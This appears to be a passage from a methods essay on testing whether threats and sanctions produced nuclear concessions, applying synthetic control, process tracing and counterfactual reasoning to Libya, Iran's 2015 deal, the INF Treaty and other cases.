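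A plain before-and-after comparison still supports the conclusion that the strikes almost certainly caused the immediate loss of access. Inspectors visited the enrichment plant at Fordow on 10 June 2025 and a pilot plant at Natanz the next day, and seventeen months later they had not returned to either. Access had been shrinking since 2021, but nothing in that trend suggests that inspectors would have lost both plants overnight. It is harder to say how far the strikes explain the refusals since then. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that "acts of aggression and the continuation of threats" made normal inspections impossible. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iranian state media, reports the same defence that November. Researchers should see this explanation if threats cause secrecy, but a government that wanted to hide its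 uranium anyway would give it too.

### Outcomes these designs can handle

Synthetic control works best for outcomes that many countries record in the same way every year. The treated country must also fall within the range of the comparison countries, known as donors, and the treatment must not affect those donors. Economists have used the method to study Iran's income, foreign investment and military spending. The table applies these requirements to the outcomes that matter most for a study of threats.

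| Outcome | Can these designs estimate the effect? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Yes | Sanctions divert trade to other countries, which then no longer count as untreated. |
| Military spending | Yes, over several years | Governments hide part of their budgets, and neighbours may rearm in response to the same crisis. |
| Research output | Yes, while scientists keep publishing | A threatened government may classify the work, which looks like a decline. |
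| Inspectors' access | Only by comparing before with after | No donor has had similar inspections, and danger can keep inspectors out as well as refusal. |
| Enriched uranium | No | Suitable donors do not exist, and the measurements may stop when the threat is carried out. |
| Signed limits | No | Neither the target nor the donors have an agreement beforehand, so every set of weights fits equally well. |

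The difficulty with trade can be large. Laudati and Pesaran cite Haidar's finding that Iran redirected two-thirds of its sanctioned non-oil exports to other countries between 2006 and 2011. If a donor buys those goods cheaply and resells them, the sanctions raise its own exports, and the estimated loss to Iran is too large.

Military spending can help test whether threats strengthen hardliners. If they do, a threatened country should spend more on arms than its synthetic control. Even clearly higher spending would not show that the government had become less willing to sign limits, since states sometimes build up their forces to bargain from a stronger position.

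Research output could in principle reveal how a threat affects a rival's AI program, but China would be a hard case. A synthetic China would be a weighted average of other countries, so it could never publish more papers or spend more on research than the largest of them. The only economy of similar size is the United States, which in most scenarios would be the country making the threat. Researchers could compare growth rates instead, but nearly all the remaining countries have much smaller AI programs than China's, and rivals have little reason to threaten them.

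## How can a handful of cases be compared rigorously?

When no average of other countries is a good comparison for a threatened country, researchers can study how its government reached its decision and compare that with a few other governments' decisions. Historians have always studied how governments reach decisions, but two historians of the same crisis often ask different questions, which makes their findings hard to combine. George and Bennett, in *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison*, describe a remedy that George developed in the 1970s for problems such as deterrence. The researcher asks the same theory-based questions about each of a few cases and ignores details that don't bear on them. George wanted to discourage leaders from relying on a single historical analogy when they faced a new rival.

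### Choosing cases and questions

A researcher first decides what the cases are examples of. The Cuban missile crisis can be studied as a case of deterrence, coercive diplomacy or crisis management, and the researcher needs different facts for each. George and Bennett recommend a narrow class of cases because the findings will be more precise. For threats and arms control, one workable class is episodes in which one government threatened another to make it give up a nuclear weapons program or accept inspections.

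The cases should then vary in both threat and outcome. The United States threatened South Korea, which gave up its program, and Pakistan, which built a bomb. The researcher should also include states that faced little or no threat, such as Sweden, which abandoned its weapons research, and France, which did not. George and Bennett warn against choosing a case only because it is interesting or well documented.

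Researchers can also split one country's history into periods before and after a change, but this carries the same risk as the before-and-after studies of Iran.

The questions must be general enough to fit every case. A study of coercive nonproliferation might ask:

1. What did the threatening government demand, and did the demand change?
2. What harm did it threaten, and how credible did the target find the threat?
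3. What did it promise in return for compliance, and did the target believe the promise?
4. Who in the target state argued for giving way or holding out, and on what grounds?
5. When did the decision change, and what had happened just before?
6. What else could explain the change, such as a new leader, lack of money or technical failure?
7. What did the target give up, who checked, and how long did the concession last?

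The answers need more detail than "success" or "failure". George and Richard Smoke found that deterrence had failed in several ways, each with its own explanation. Other researchers distinguished between explicit ultimatums, tacit ultimatums, pressure that a government raises gradually, and pressure it applies just to see what happens. Keeping to the questions takes discipline when several people write the cases. In a study of how the US Senate ratifies arms control treaties, Michael Krepon and Dan Caldwell kept the authors to the questions by checking each case against common guidelines.

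### Tracing the steps within a case

Asking the same questions of each case can show that threats and concessions occurred together, but not that one caused the other. Process tracing tests a causal claim using evidence of the steps between cause and outcome within one case. If a threat made a leader stop a weapons program, the leader must have known about the threat before deciding, and advisers may have discussed it.

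Suppose a researcher begins by thinking it 50 per cent likely that a threat caused a halt. She then learns that the leader first asked how to stop the program within days of the threat. She judges that this had a probability of 0.6 if the threat caused the halt and 0.2 if it did not. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75, or 75 per cent.

The clue's diagnostic value is how many times more likely it is under one hypothesis than under its rival, here 0.6 divided by 0.2, or 3. If she next finds that the finance ministry had already tried to cut the program, which she thinks is twice as likely if the threat was not the cause, the probability that the threat was the cause falls to 60 per cent. This arithmetic assumes that the clues are independent, which two memoirs by members of the same delegation would not be.

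Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) sorts evidence into four tests, according to whether a hypothesis must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it. Andrew Bennett notes in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) that the scheme draws informally on Bayesian logic. The table assigns invented probabilities to each test, again starting from a prior of 50 per cent.

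| Test | Example of the evidence | Probability of the evidence if the threat caused the halt | Probability if it did not | Belief if she finds it | Belief if she looks and does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The program slowed within a year of the threat. | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | The leader knew of the threat before deciding. | 0.95 | 0.5 | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | One surviving note gives the threat as the reason. | 0.3 | 0.02 | 94% | 42% |
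| Doubly decisive | Complete minutes of the deciding meetings give the threat as the reason. | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |

A hypothesis that fails a hoop test is rejected, but many false hypotheses pass. Passing a smoking-gun test comes close to proving a hypothesis, but a true hypothesis can fail it. Collier cautions that the same evidence can count as a different test depending on what the researcher already knows. In a 2019 addendum, he endorses Sherry Zaks's point that rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive. For example, a threat and a shortage of money might both have been necessary, in which case evidence for one does not count against the other.

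### South Korea and Taiwan

The United States protected both South Korea and Taiwan while pressing them to give up nuclear weapons work. The table applies the seven questions to each case.

| Question | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Cancel the purchase of a French plant for separating plutonium, and end weapons research. | Stop work on separating plutonium (1976–77), then close the research reactor that could supply it (1988). |
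| Threat | Washington would hold back finance for power reactors and reconsider the alliance. | Washington would end the nuclear cooperation on which Taiwan's power stations relied. |
| Promise | American protection would continue. President Carter weakened this in 1977 by planning to withdraw ground troops, and President Reagan restored it in 1981. | Cooperation and protection would continue, but Washington ended diplomatic relations in 1979 and the defence treaty a year later. |
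| Internal argument | Little is public about the debate around President Park Chung-hee. | The physicist Wu Ta-you advised against a bomb in the 1960s. Later debates are obscure. |
| Timing | Seoul cancelled the French plant in January 1976 and ended the remaining weapons work around 1981. | Taipei promised in September 1976 not to separate plutonium. It closed the reactor in 1988, after a senior nuclear scientist defected to the United States. |
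| Other causes | Park's intelligence chief killed him in 1979. His successor, Chun Doo-hwan, had seized power and wanted American recognition. | President Chiang Ching-kuo died in January 1988, the month the scientist's defection came to a head. |
| Result | South Korea built no bomb, though its scientists later carried out small undeclared experiments. | The 1976 promise did not end the effort, but the 1988 closure lasted. |

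In both countries American pressure came before the concessions, so the claim that threats mattered passes a hoop test. But both governments gave way twice, and the explanation depends on which date the researcher chooses. South Korea cancelled the plant under a direct threat in 1976, then ended the remaining work in 1981 as a new American president promised to keep troops in the country. A researcher who dates the concession to 1976 will credit the threat, while one who dates it to 1981 will probably credit the promise. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) dates it to 1981, although his definition of a concession includes cancelling a contract to buy technology.

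Treating the threat and the promise as separate causes may also be a mistake. In the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, Andrew Coe reviews Nicholas Miller's book and objects to the book's claim that inducements work less well than sanctions, because the two are mirror images. Telling Seoul that troops would stay if it gave up the bomb was much the same as telling it that they would leave if it did not.

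American cables describe the pressure on Seoul in detail, but they mostly record what South Korean officials told American ones, and those officials had reason to sound cooperative. Without the two governments' internal papers, we cannot tell whether Chun acted because he was reassured about the troops or because he needed Reagan's endorsement. Taiwan's second concession raises a similar problem. The proof that the defector gave Washington made denial useless and increased the pressure on Taipei, but it also left Taipei with little to lose by admitting the work.

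### Who persuaded Libya?

On 19 December 2003, days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and admit inspectors. Vice President Dick Cheney called the decision "one of the great by-products" of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In *Who "Won" Libya?*, Jentleson and Whytock compare this explanation with others. Martin Indyk, who had led secret talks with Libya under President Clinton, said its disarmament had not required a war. Libya's prime minister credited his government's own study of the national interest.

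Each of these men was claiming credit for his own side, so their statements have little diagnostic value. A statement by Richard Armitage, deputy secretary of state under President George W. Bush, has more, because he had reason to agree with Cheney but said that Saddam's capture had nothing to do with it.

The timing supports Armitage. According to Pauly's chronology, secret talks began in May 1999. In early 2003 Muammar Qaddafi's son Seif al-Islam told British intelligence that Libya wanted to clear the air about its weapons, and negotiations opened in March, before the invasion of Iraq. Between 1 and 12 December Libyan officials admitted their nuclear ambitions to visiting experts and handed over designs for a warhead. Most of the concession came before Saddam's capture, so the claim that the capture caused it fails a hoop test. Qaddafi hesitated after hearing of the capture. His government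 suggested postponing the announcement and asked for assurances that Washington would not try to overthrow him. It went ahead only after the British prime minister, Tony Blair, telephoned him.

The wider threat of invasion passes the same test, because American forces were already gathering around Iraq when Seif made contact. Qaddafi had also become afraid after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and asked Arab leaders to vouch for him in Washington. But around the turn of 2002, Libya paid the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan $100–200 million for a complete centrifuge plant. Fear seems to have pushed Libya towards both talks and a bomb at the same time.

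Jentleson and Whytock explain the outcome by comparing three periods of American coercion of Libya, which failed from 1981 to 1988, had mixed results from 1989 to 1998, and succeeded from 1999 to 2003. They argue that coercion works best when its aims are proportionate to the means, each side rewards the other's concessions, and the threat is credible. They also ask whether influential people in the target state pass the pressure on to the leader or block it. In the 1980s the threat was credible, since the United States bombed Tripoli in 1986, but Washington wanted Qaddafi gone and offered him nothing for changing his policy. The raid strengthened him at home. He also found other buyers for Libya's oil, and Italy's share of it rose from 19 to 33 per cent between 1980 and 1987.

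They conclude that a balance of credible force and skilful diplomacy, together with Libya's economic and political weakness, produced the success. This fits the sequence of events well, but the framework has more explanatory factors than there are periods to compare. Other conditions also changed over those years, as the Soviet Union, Libya's protector, collapsed and Qaddafi survived an attempted coup in 1993. The explanation of the early failure is better supported, because Pauly, using a different framework, also finds that the aim of removing Qaddafi left nothing to bargain over.

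### Why credible threats fail

Pauly argues that researchers and officials pay too much attention to whether a target believes the threat and too little to assurance. Like Mueller, he thinks credibility and assurance can conflict, a problem he calls the assurance dilemma. Steps that make a threat more credible, such as massing troops or recruiting allies, can make it harder to believe that the threatener will hold back once the target complies.

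He identifies three reasons why even a sincere promise not to punish a target that complies may fail to convince. The threatener may have other demands tied to the same punishment, so conceding on one brings no relief. Allies or domestic opponents may punish the target anyway. The target may also fear that confessing will reveal something its rival did not know and invite new demands. The threatening government can respond by tying each punishment to a single demand, keeping potential spoilers out of the talks, and showing the target how much it already knows.

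Libya's rivals did all three. In 1998 they offered to lift UN sanctions in return for the two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, while American sanctions remained tied to weapons. Libya handed over the suspects the next year. In 2003 the negotiators hid the talks from Israel and from John Bolton, a hawkish American official. In October they seized centrifuge parts bound for Libya aboard a ship, the *BBC China*, and told Libya's intelligence chief about the seizure privately. Libya let in a first team of experts within two weeks. In November the negotiators played the intelligence chief a recording of Khan discussing the program with a Libyan official, and Libya made fuller admissions the following month.

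Pauly rates the American threat as equally credible in March and December 2003, but rates the assurance as low in March and high in December, when Libya gave way. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the assurance, because the seizure between those dates also changed the threat. It took away equipment that Libya needed and gave its rivals evidence they could publish. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, wrote that he hoped the incident would give Libya "greater incentive to renounce" its weapons. In a Libyan transcript that journalists found after Qaddafi fell, an American negotiator remarks that in other circumstances the information might be used against Libya. He also spoke of restoring relations in the same meeting.

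The seizure would therefore be likely whether pressure or reassurance was decisive. The secrecy is better evidence for Pauly's argument, because a government that wanted only to frighten or disgrace Libya would have publicised the catch, as Bolton planned to do. Seif later said that the discreet handling had reassured his father. He had an interest in describing the surrender as an agreement between friends, but Qaddafi's hesitation after Saddam's capture is harder to dismiss, because fear alone should have made him hurry. On balance, the Libyan evidence favours a combination of threat and assurance over either alone, and gives little support to the idea that the invasion of Iraq was enough.

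The assurance did not have to be permanent to work. In 2011 American and British aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Qaddafi, although Britain had promised in writing in 2006 not to use force. Pauly finds that, by the accounts of President Obama and his advisers, the 2003 bargain played little part in the decision to intervene.

### Pauly's other cases

Pauly counts 34 countries that sought nuclear weapons. Rivals or allies threatened fourteen of them with force or sanctions in 21 attempts, and the target made some nuclear concession in fifteen of those attempts (71 per cent). Miller found a far lower success rate for American sanctions, partly because Pauly counts any concession, even a temporary one, and includes threats of force. Pauly's list also includes Belarus and Kazakhstan, which inherited Soviet weapons and never built their own. He uses the figures to choose cases, not as evidence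 for his theory.

From this list he studies South Africa, Iraq and Libya, along with Iran, and leaves out American allies such as South Korea and Taiwan. He wanted states that had run a serious weapons program, faced pressure to end it and eventually complied, and that had left some surviving records or testimony of their own. He then compares periods within each country.

For the South African case, Pauly uses the archives of the apartheid government. Its leaders believed that giving up their nuclear program would bring no relief, because the sanctions were also meant to end apartheid. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues, but Congress passed broad anti-apartheid sanctions in 1986. Pauly argues that South Africa later dismantled its bombs because its white leaders did not want a Black-majority government to inherit them. He still counts South Africa from 1989 among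 the fifteen concessions, so a rise in that total is not always evidence that coercion worked.

His most revealing documents are recordings of Saddam's meetings with advisers, which American forces captured in Iraq in 2003. After the 1991 Gulf War Iraq destroyed its banned weapons and admitted inspectors, expecting sanctions to end soon. It disclosed about as much of its past work as it thought its enemies already knew. It told inspectors more after Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and former weapons chief, defected in 1995. As sanctions continued, Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. He ended cooperation in 1998.

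Saddam made the remark privately to subordinates, so it is far stronger evidence than a speech to the United Nations would be. But it does not show that better assurance would have kept the inspectors in Iraq. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that compliance on weapons alone should end the sanctions. Saddam may have defied the inspectors either because he doubted a promise of sanctions relief or because no one was offering it. Pauly thinks his theory explains Iraq best between 1993 and 1998, before a US law openly backed Saddam's overthrow.

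### Few cases, chosen partly by outcome

Process tracing supplies many observations within each case, which can make one explanation of that case much more likely than another. It cannot show how often threats succeed, and a common objection is that three or four cases cannot support a general rule. Earlier cases also influenced later ones, since Qaddafi watched what happened to Saddam, and later governments watched what happened to Qaddafi.

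Pauly preferred states that eventually complied, so he partly chose cases by their outcome. George and Bennett do not think this invalidates a study. Concessions are the right cases for testing the claim that a target never gives way without some assurance, because a single concession made without assurance would refute it. But the claim is nearly true by logic, since a target that is certain of being punished anyway has nothing to gain by complying. It is harder to establish how much a given promise raises the chance of a concession. That requires cases in which the target believed the promise and still refused, and Pauly's Libyan periods include none.

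George and Bennett advise researchers who use leaders' own accounts to ask who is speaking, to whom, for what purpose and in what circumstances. The same questions apply to classified papers, because officials write some of them to protect their reputations. George and Bennett cite a scholar who spent a year in a national security office and saw staff deliberately distort the secret record of important decisions. They add that officials may agree on a policy for different reasons, so looking for a single motive can mislead researchers.

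Governments also choose which documents to release. In the 1990s Boris Yeltsin's government released Soviet documents on the invasion of Afghanistan to embarrass the Communist Party, but it released nothing comparable on its own war in Chechnya. Libya's state archives may not have survived the 2011 war, and few American documents on the 2003 talks are public. Pauly therefore relies on participants' recollections and interviews that Braut-Hegghammer conducted with Libyan officials before the war.

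Closed archives limit what a researcher can infer from finding nothing. In the earlier example, failing to find a note giving the threat as the reason lowered the probability from 50 to 42 per cent. If only one such note in ten survives and becomes public, failing to find one lowers it only to 49 per cent.

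## When is it justified to say that coercion produced an agreement?

Process tracing can show that leaders discussed a threat before they gave way. But the claim that the threat produced the agreement also implies that without it there would have been no agreement, or a later or different one. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that researchers who cannot run an experiment have only two ways to support such a claim. They can look for real cases that are similar but lack the cause, or they can imagine the same case without the cause and argue about what would have followed. Arms control agreements between rivals are few and differ greatly, so most claims about what produced them depend on the second method, whether or not the writer says so.

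### Rules for imagining a different history

It is easy to invent a counterfactual history that suits one's conclusion, and the historian E. H. Carr dismissed such histories as a parlour game. In 1996 the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging them, which Levy (2015) revised and extended in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*.

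A counterfactual should change as little of history as possible. A few more votes in Florida would have made Al Gore president in 2001, so historians can usefully ask whether he would have invaded Iraq. They cannot say much about a Cold War with a democratic Soviet Union, because whatever made the country democratic would have changed much else. Fearon therefore expects the method to work better for single decisions than for large forces such as nationalism. Levy adds that having leaders choose an option they rejected as too costly is not a small change, because they would have needed different beliefs to choose it. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (University of Turku, 2020), Virmajoki objects that a factor can explain an event even if removing it takes a far-fetched change. He accepts the rule as practical advice, because a far-fetched world is hard to compare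 with any real case.

The rest of the imagined history must also be consistent with the change, a requirement that Fearon, following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, calls cotenability. Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown almost as fast in the nineteenth century without railways, partly because inventors would have developed the car sooner. Jon Elster replied that a country able to build cars that early could also have built railways. Claims about threats can fail in the same way. Suppose Washington had never imposed its heaviest sanctions on Iran. If the reason is that Iran never hid an enrichment plant, then Iran would also have had less to give up, and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of the sanctions.

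Nobody can observe the imagined history, so any conclusion about what the change would have caused has to rest on a general claim supported by other evidence. That claim should have further consequences that researchers can check. If losing half its oil exports pushes a government to accept limits, a similar loss at another time should push it the same way. Levy concedes that international relations has few well-established laws, so this support is often thin. The argument also gets weaker as it needs more steps. If it needs five, and each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is only about 33 per cent.

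A threat may also have only hastened an agreement that some other event would have produced a year later. The United States escalated the Vietnam War after an attack on its base at Pleiku in 1965, but McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, remarked that Pleikus are like streetcars, meaning that another occasion to escalate would soon have come along.

Finally, the claim that coercion produced an agreement has to be more convincing than the strongest competing explanation. Richard Ned Lebow argues that without the assassination in Sarajevo in 1914, growing Russian power would have forced Germany into a more defensive strategy by 1917, making war less likely. Levy replies that German leaders would have foreseen this and had more reason to fight before it happened. Fearon adds that to say one cause mattered more than another, a researcher needs at least two imagined histories,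 each with a different cause removed.

The word "produced" can also mean several things. A threat was necessary if there would have been no agreement without it. It was sufficient if it would have brought an agreement whatever the other conditions were. Or it may only have changed the date or the terms. Levy points out that a claim of sufficiency implies nothing definite about a world without the threat, so the way to test it is to look for times when a government faced the same threat and did not agree. For the sentence "the threat produced the agreement", these rules become eight questions:

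1. Without the threat, would there have been no agreement, a later one, or one with different terms?
2. Could the threatener easily have held back, and what else would that have changed?
3. Did the target move after it learned of the threat, and how long after?
4. What reasons of its own did the target have, and did the threat create any of them?
5. What did the threatener give up, and when?
6. Was the same deal on offer earlier, and who refused it?
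7. What happened when the target faced similar pressure at other times?
8. What does the best rival explanation account for that this one does not?

### The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran

Under the JCPOA, Iran removed two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium, agreed to redesign a reactor and accepted unusually close inspection. The case for crediting sanctions begins with the economic damage that followed the EU oil embargo and the SWIFT cut-off of 2012. According to Pauly, crude oil exports fell by half between 2011 and 2013, the economy shrank by 9 per cent between 2012 and 2014, and inflation reached 40 per cent. American forces also visibly prepared for air strikes.

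Milder methods had already failed. In 2009 President Obama offered talks without preconditions and wrote twice to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who did not take up the proposal for direct talks. In the summer of 2012, as the new sanctions hurt Iran's economy, American and Iranian officials began meeting secretly in Oman. Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in June 2013 after telling voters that it was good to have centrifuges spinning as long as people's livelihoods were too. That December, in remarks quoted by Jadaliyya, Obama said that the sanctions had brought Rouhani to power.

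The timing is also evidence against crediting sanctions. The National Interest's *5 Lessons from Getting Iran to the Table* points out that Iran agreed in January 2012 to meet the six powers it was negotiating with, nearly two weeks before the EU adopted its sanctions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because European governments had been publicly preparing the oil embargo, and a threat can work before anyone carries it out. But Iran also agreed to meet after the United States and the EU had stopped insisting that it suspend all enrichment before talks, so the timing alone cannot show whether the threat or this concession persuaded Iran.

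The larger concession came in August 2013, when American officials told Iran that they would consider allowing very limited enrichment under close monitoring. LSE's *The Iran Nuclear Deal* (2015) asks why Washington and its partners felt compelled to accept Iranian enrichment if sanctions were so effective. The explanation from NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group that favours diplomacy, is that Obama concluded Iran would reach the threshold of a weapon before sanctions broke its resistance. In January 2012 the US defence secretary had put Iran's "breakout time", roughly how long it would need to make enough material for a bomb, at twelve months. A year later the figure was eight to twelve weeks. On this account, sanctions were putting pressure on Iran, but its centrifuges were also putting pressure on Washington.

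The best evidence on whether the deal was available earlier comes from talks at Almaty, Kazakhstan, in spring 2013, which MERIP's *Learning from the Past in the Iranian Nuclear Dispute* (2014) describes. Iran reportedly offered to suspend enrichment to 20 per cent and convert its stockpile to a form that is harder to enrich further. In return it wanted recognition of its right to enrich and relief from some banking sanctions. The six powers offered only modest relief on trade in gold, metals and petrochemicals, and each side rejected the other's terms. In the interim agreement that November, Iran promised to stop enriching above 5 per cent, dilute its 20 per cent uranium and install no new centrifuges. It gained access to $7 billion of frozen money and the prospect of a limited enrichment program.

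Iran's side of the November bargain therefore looked much like what its negotiators had offered before Rouhani's election. Severe sanctions were in place both times, but the Iranian president and the American position on enrichment had changed.

Pauly thinks Rouhani's election and the American acceptance of Iranian enrichment mattered less than people suppose. The Oman channel opened while Rouhani's hardline predecessor, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, was still in office, so the election cannot explain why secret talks began. Rouhani may still have made an agreement quicker. On enrichment, Pauly notes that a proposal of June 2006 already allowed for an Iranian plant in a final settlement. Richard Nephew, an American sanctions official, told him that Iran had long taken this for granted. But the 2006 proposal differed from the eventual deal because it required Iran to suspend enrichment first and left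 its resumption to a later review. Iran was still asking for recognition of its right to enrich in the spring of 2013, which suggests that it did not consider the matter settled.

The table sorts the main periods by how heavy the sanctions were and what Washington would accept.

| | Washington wants enrichment to stop | Washington accepts limited enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| **Lighter sanctions** | 2009–11: no agreement | Not tried |
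| **Severe sanctions** | 2012 to spring 2013 and 2018–20: no agreement | Late 2013 to 2015: agreement. 2021: no agreement |

Severe sanctions alone were not enough to produce an agreement with Iran. Pauly observes that after 2018 Iran's oil exports fell well below the level at which it had made concessions, yet it expanded its nuclear program. Combining severe sanctions with American acceptance of enrichment was not enough either, since in 2021 Iran wanted a guarantee that Washington would not abandon a deal again. There is stronger evidence that American acceptance of enrichment was necessary, because Iran never agreed to a lasting end to enrichment under any level of pressure.

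Whether sanctions were necessary depends on what would have happened if Obama had offered limited enrichment in 2009 and the heaviest sanctions had never come, a cell with no cases. Iran might well have signed something, but relief from those sanctions was the main thing it received in 2015. Without them the six powers would have had much less to offer, so a deal that removed two-thirds of the centrifuges seems unlikely. The defensible claim is that sanctions tightened the terms and probably brought the talks forward. Rouhani's election probably affected the date too, but a researcher cannot remove the sanctions and leave him in office, because they may have helped elect him. LSE also credits quarrels among Iranian conservatives after 2009, which would have helped him with or without the sanctions.

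### The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles

Iran was much weaker than the countries pressing it. The INF Treaty is a better guide to rivals of equal strength, since each superpower could destroy the other and neither could use sanctions to force the other to give in. The treaty required both to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying a new intermediate-range nuclear missile, the SS-20, within reach of Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO announced that it would station American Pershing II and cruise missiles there from 1983, and offered negotiations that might make this unnecessary. This was a compellent threat, because NATO would deploy its missiles unless the Soviet Union gave up weapons it was already deploying. In 1981 President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would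 cancel its missiles if Moscow scrapped its own. Moscow refused, and Soviet negotiators walked out when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983.

Supporters of the deployment can point out that six years after rejecting the zero option, the Soviet Union signed something very close to it. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in March 1985, told The Moscow Times (2012) that the Pershings, five minutes' flight from Moscow, had been "like holding a gun to our head". He called the SS-20 deployment a mistake because it had allowed the United States to install the Pershings.

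Private records support what Gorbachev said in that interview, though he gave it 25 years later and had an interest in making his largest concession look like the correction of someone else's error. Minutes published by the National Security Archive show the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, discussing whether to separate the missiles from other arms issues. Gorbachev supported the idea and said that otherwise Western Europe would not agree to remove the Pershings. Zubok reports in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that the Politburo Gorbachev inherited already wanted to resume arms talks and was worried about the Pershings and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles.

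The case against crediting coercion starts with the Soviet walkout from the negotiations, which was the first effect of carrying out the threat. Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko then died in office without giving up the SS-20s. The treaty came only under Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted fewer nuclear weapons and was ready to admit inspectors. He may also have had less to lose than Soviet generals believed. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* attributes the original SS-20 deployment largely to the military-industrial complex, which gave little thought to the political consequences.

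The dates count against both cases in their simple forms. Moscow agreed to resume arms talks in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took over and while NATO was still deploying its missiles. If the Soviets had been refusing to bargain under duress, they should have waited for NATO to soften the threat. Diplomacy did suffer, but for about sixteen months, from the walkout until talks resumed in March 1985.

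But Gorbachev did not sign quickly either. Early in 1986 he proposed to eliminate the missiles and make deep cuts in strategic weapons, but only if Reagan abandoned SDI research, according to the US State Department's *Milestones*. Reagan refused, and the talks stalled. In ADST's oral history *The INF Treaty Part II* (2016), an American diplomat recalls that Moscow dropped this condition for a time and restored it at the Reykjavik summit that October. Gorbachev finally offered a separate missile treaty on 28 February 1987.

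The Pershings had been in place throughout, so they cannot explain why he changed his position that month. Two other influences fit the date better. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty 1987-2019* (2019) summarises a conversation from early 1987 in which American representatives told Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, that progress was impossible while Moscow linked the issues. In the Politburo discussion, Yegor Ligachev, a senior member, argued that an immediate offer on medium-range missiles would win over public opinion without weakening Soviet defences. The change of position was as much a choice about diplomacy and propaganda as a response to danger.

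The United States also made concessions. It destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, and Gorbachev says he insisted that the monitoring of missile factories cover a plant in Utah as well as Soviet ones. Some NATO governments worried that the zero option would leave them exposed to the Soviet bloc's larger conventional forces, until European public opinion led them to accept it. The threat was unusually easy to remove, because once Moscow complied it could watch the Americans destroy the missiles it had feared.

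Following Fearon's advice means imagining one history without the deployment and another without Gorbachev. In the first, West Germany's parliament refuses the missiles in November 1983, as the opposition wanted. The governing parties had just won an election, so this would be a substantial change, but protests against the missiles were large enough to make it imaginable. Gorbachev might still have withdrawn some SS-20s to save money or to please Western Europe, as he later withdrew troops without asking for anything in return. The economic crisis at the end of the decade might have forced more cuts. It is much harder to imagine him destroying 1,846 missiles and admitting American inspectors if there had been no Pershings for him to get removed in return.

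In the second history, the Politburo picks one of Gorbachev's older rivals in March 1985. The talks still resume because Moscow had already agreed to them, and the new leader also worries about the Pershings. He might have accepted a ceiling on both sides' missiles. A treaty that abolished the missiles and stationed inspectors beside Soviet factories would have been a much bigger break with earlier policy, and nothing Moscow did between 1983 and 1985 suggests that such a break was coming.

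The deployment was thus probably necessary for a treaty in which both sides gave up their missiles, but it was not sufficient. Gorbachev's policy determined the treaty's timing and probably its scope. The record doesn't support the claim that NATO frightened the Soviet Union into signing, since the same fear had lasted through a walkout, a change of leader and another year of deadlock over SDI without producing a treaty. Reagan was willing to trade the Pershings but not SDI, and Moscow's attempt to make him trade both delayed the treaty until Gorbachev gave up trying.

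## Do sanctions and threats rally the public in targeted states?

President Obama said that sanctions had brought Hassan Rouhani to power, which implies that outside pressure can turn voters towards a leader who wants to negotiate. Critics of coercion instead expect a rally effect, in which outside pressure raises public support for a government or policy. George W. Bush's approval ratings, for instance, rose sharply after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If threats cause rallies, a threatened government will find it harder to accept limits, because many of its citizens will see them as surrender.

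Researchers use "rally" for several reactions. Citizens may think better of their own government, think worse of the country threatening them, or turn against whatever that country demands. The last reaction matters most for arms control, where the demand is for limits on weapons.

### What random assignment adds to a poll

Iranians' national pride and confidence in the armed forces rose as sanctions tightened. In *Economic Sanctions and Nationalist Solidarity*, Farzanegan and Gholipour (2026) compared Iranian answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes, from 2005 and early 2020. The share of Iranians who were very proud of their nationality rose from 62.8 to 83.5 per cent. The share with a great deal of confidence in the armed forces rose from 21.4 to 70.2 per cent, while the share with a great deal of confidence in the civilian government rose only from 16.9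 to 18.9 per cent. Farzanegan and Gholipour interpret these changes as a rally behind the military and call the sanctions the only major external shock of the period.

That is hard to accept, because an American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani, Iran's best-known commander, about two months before the 2020 survey began. The share of Iranians who ranked strong defence forces as the country's most important aim rose by about 23 percentage points. The average across all the countries surveyed also rose, by about 11 points, although the list of countries had changed. Farzanegan and Gholipour acknowledge that comparing two surveys cannot separate the effect of sanctions from that of other events between them.

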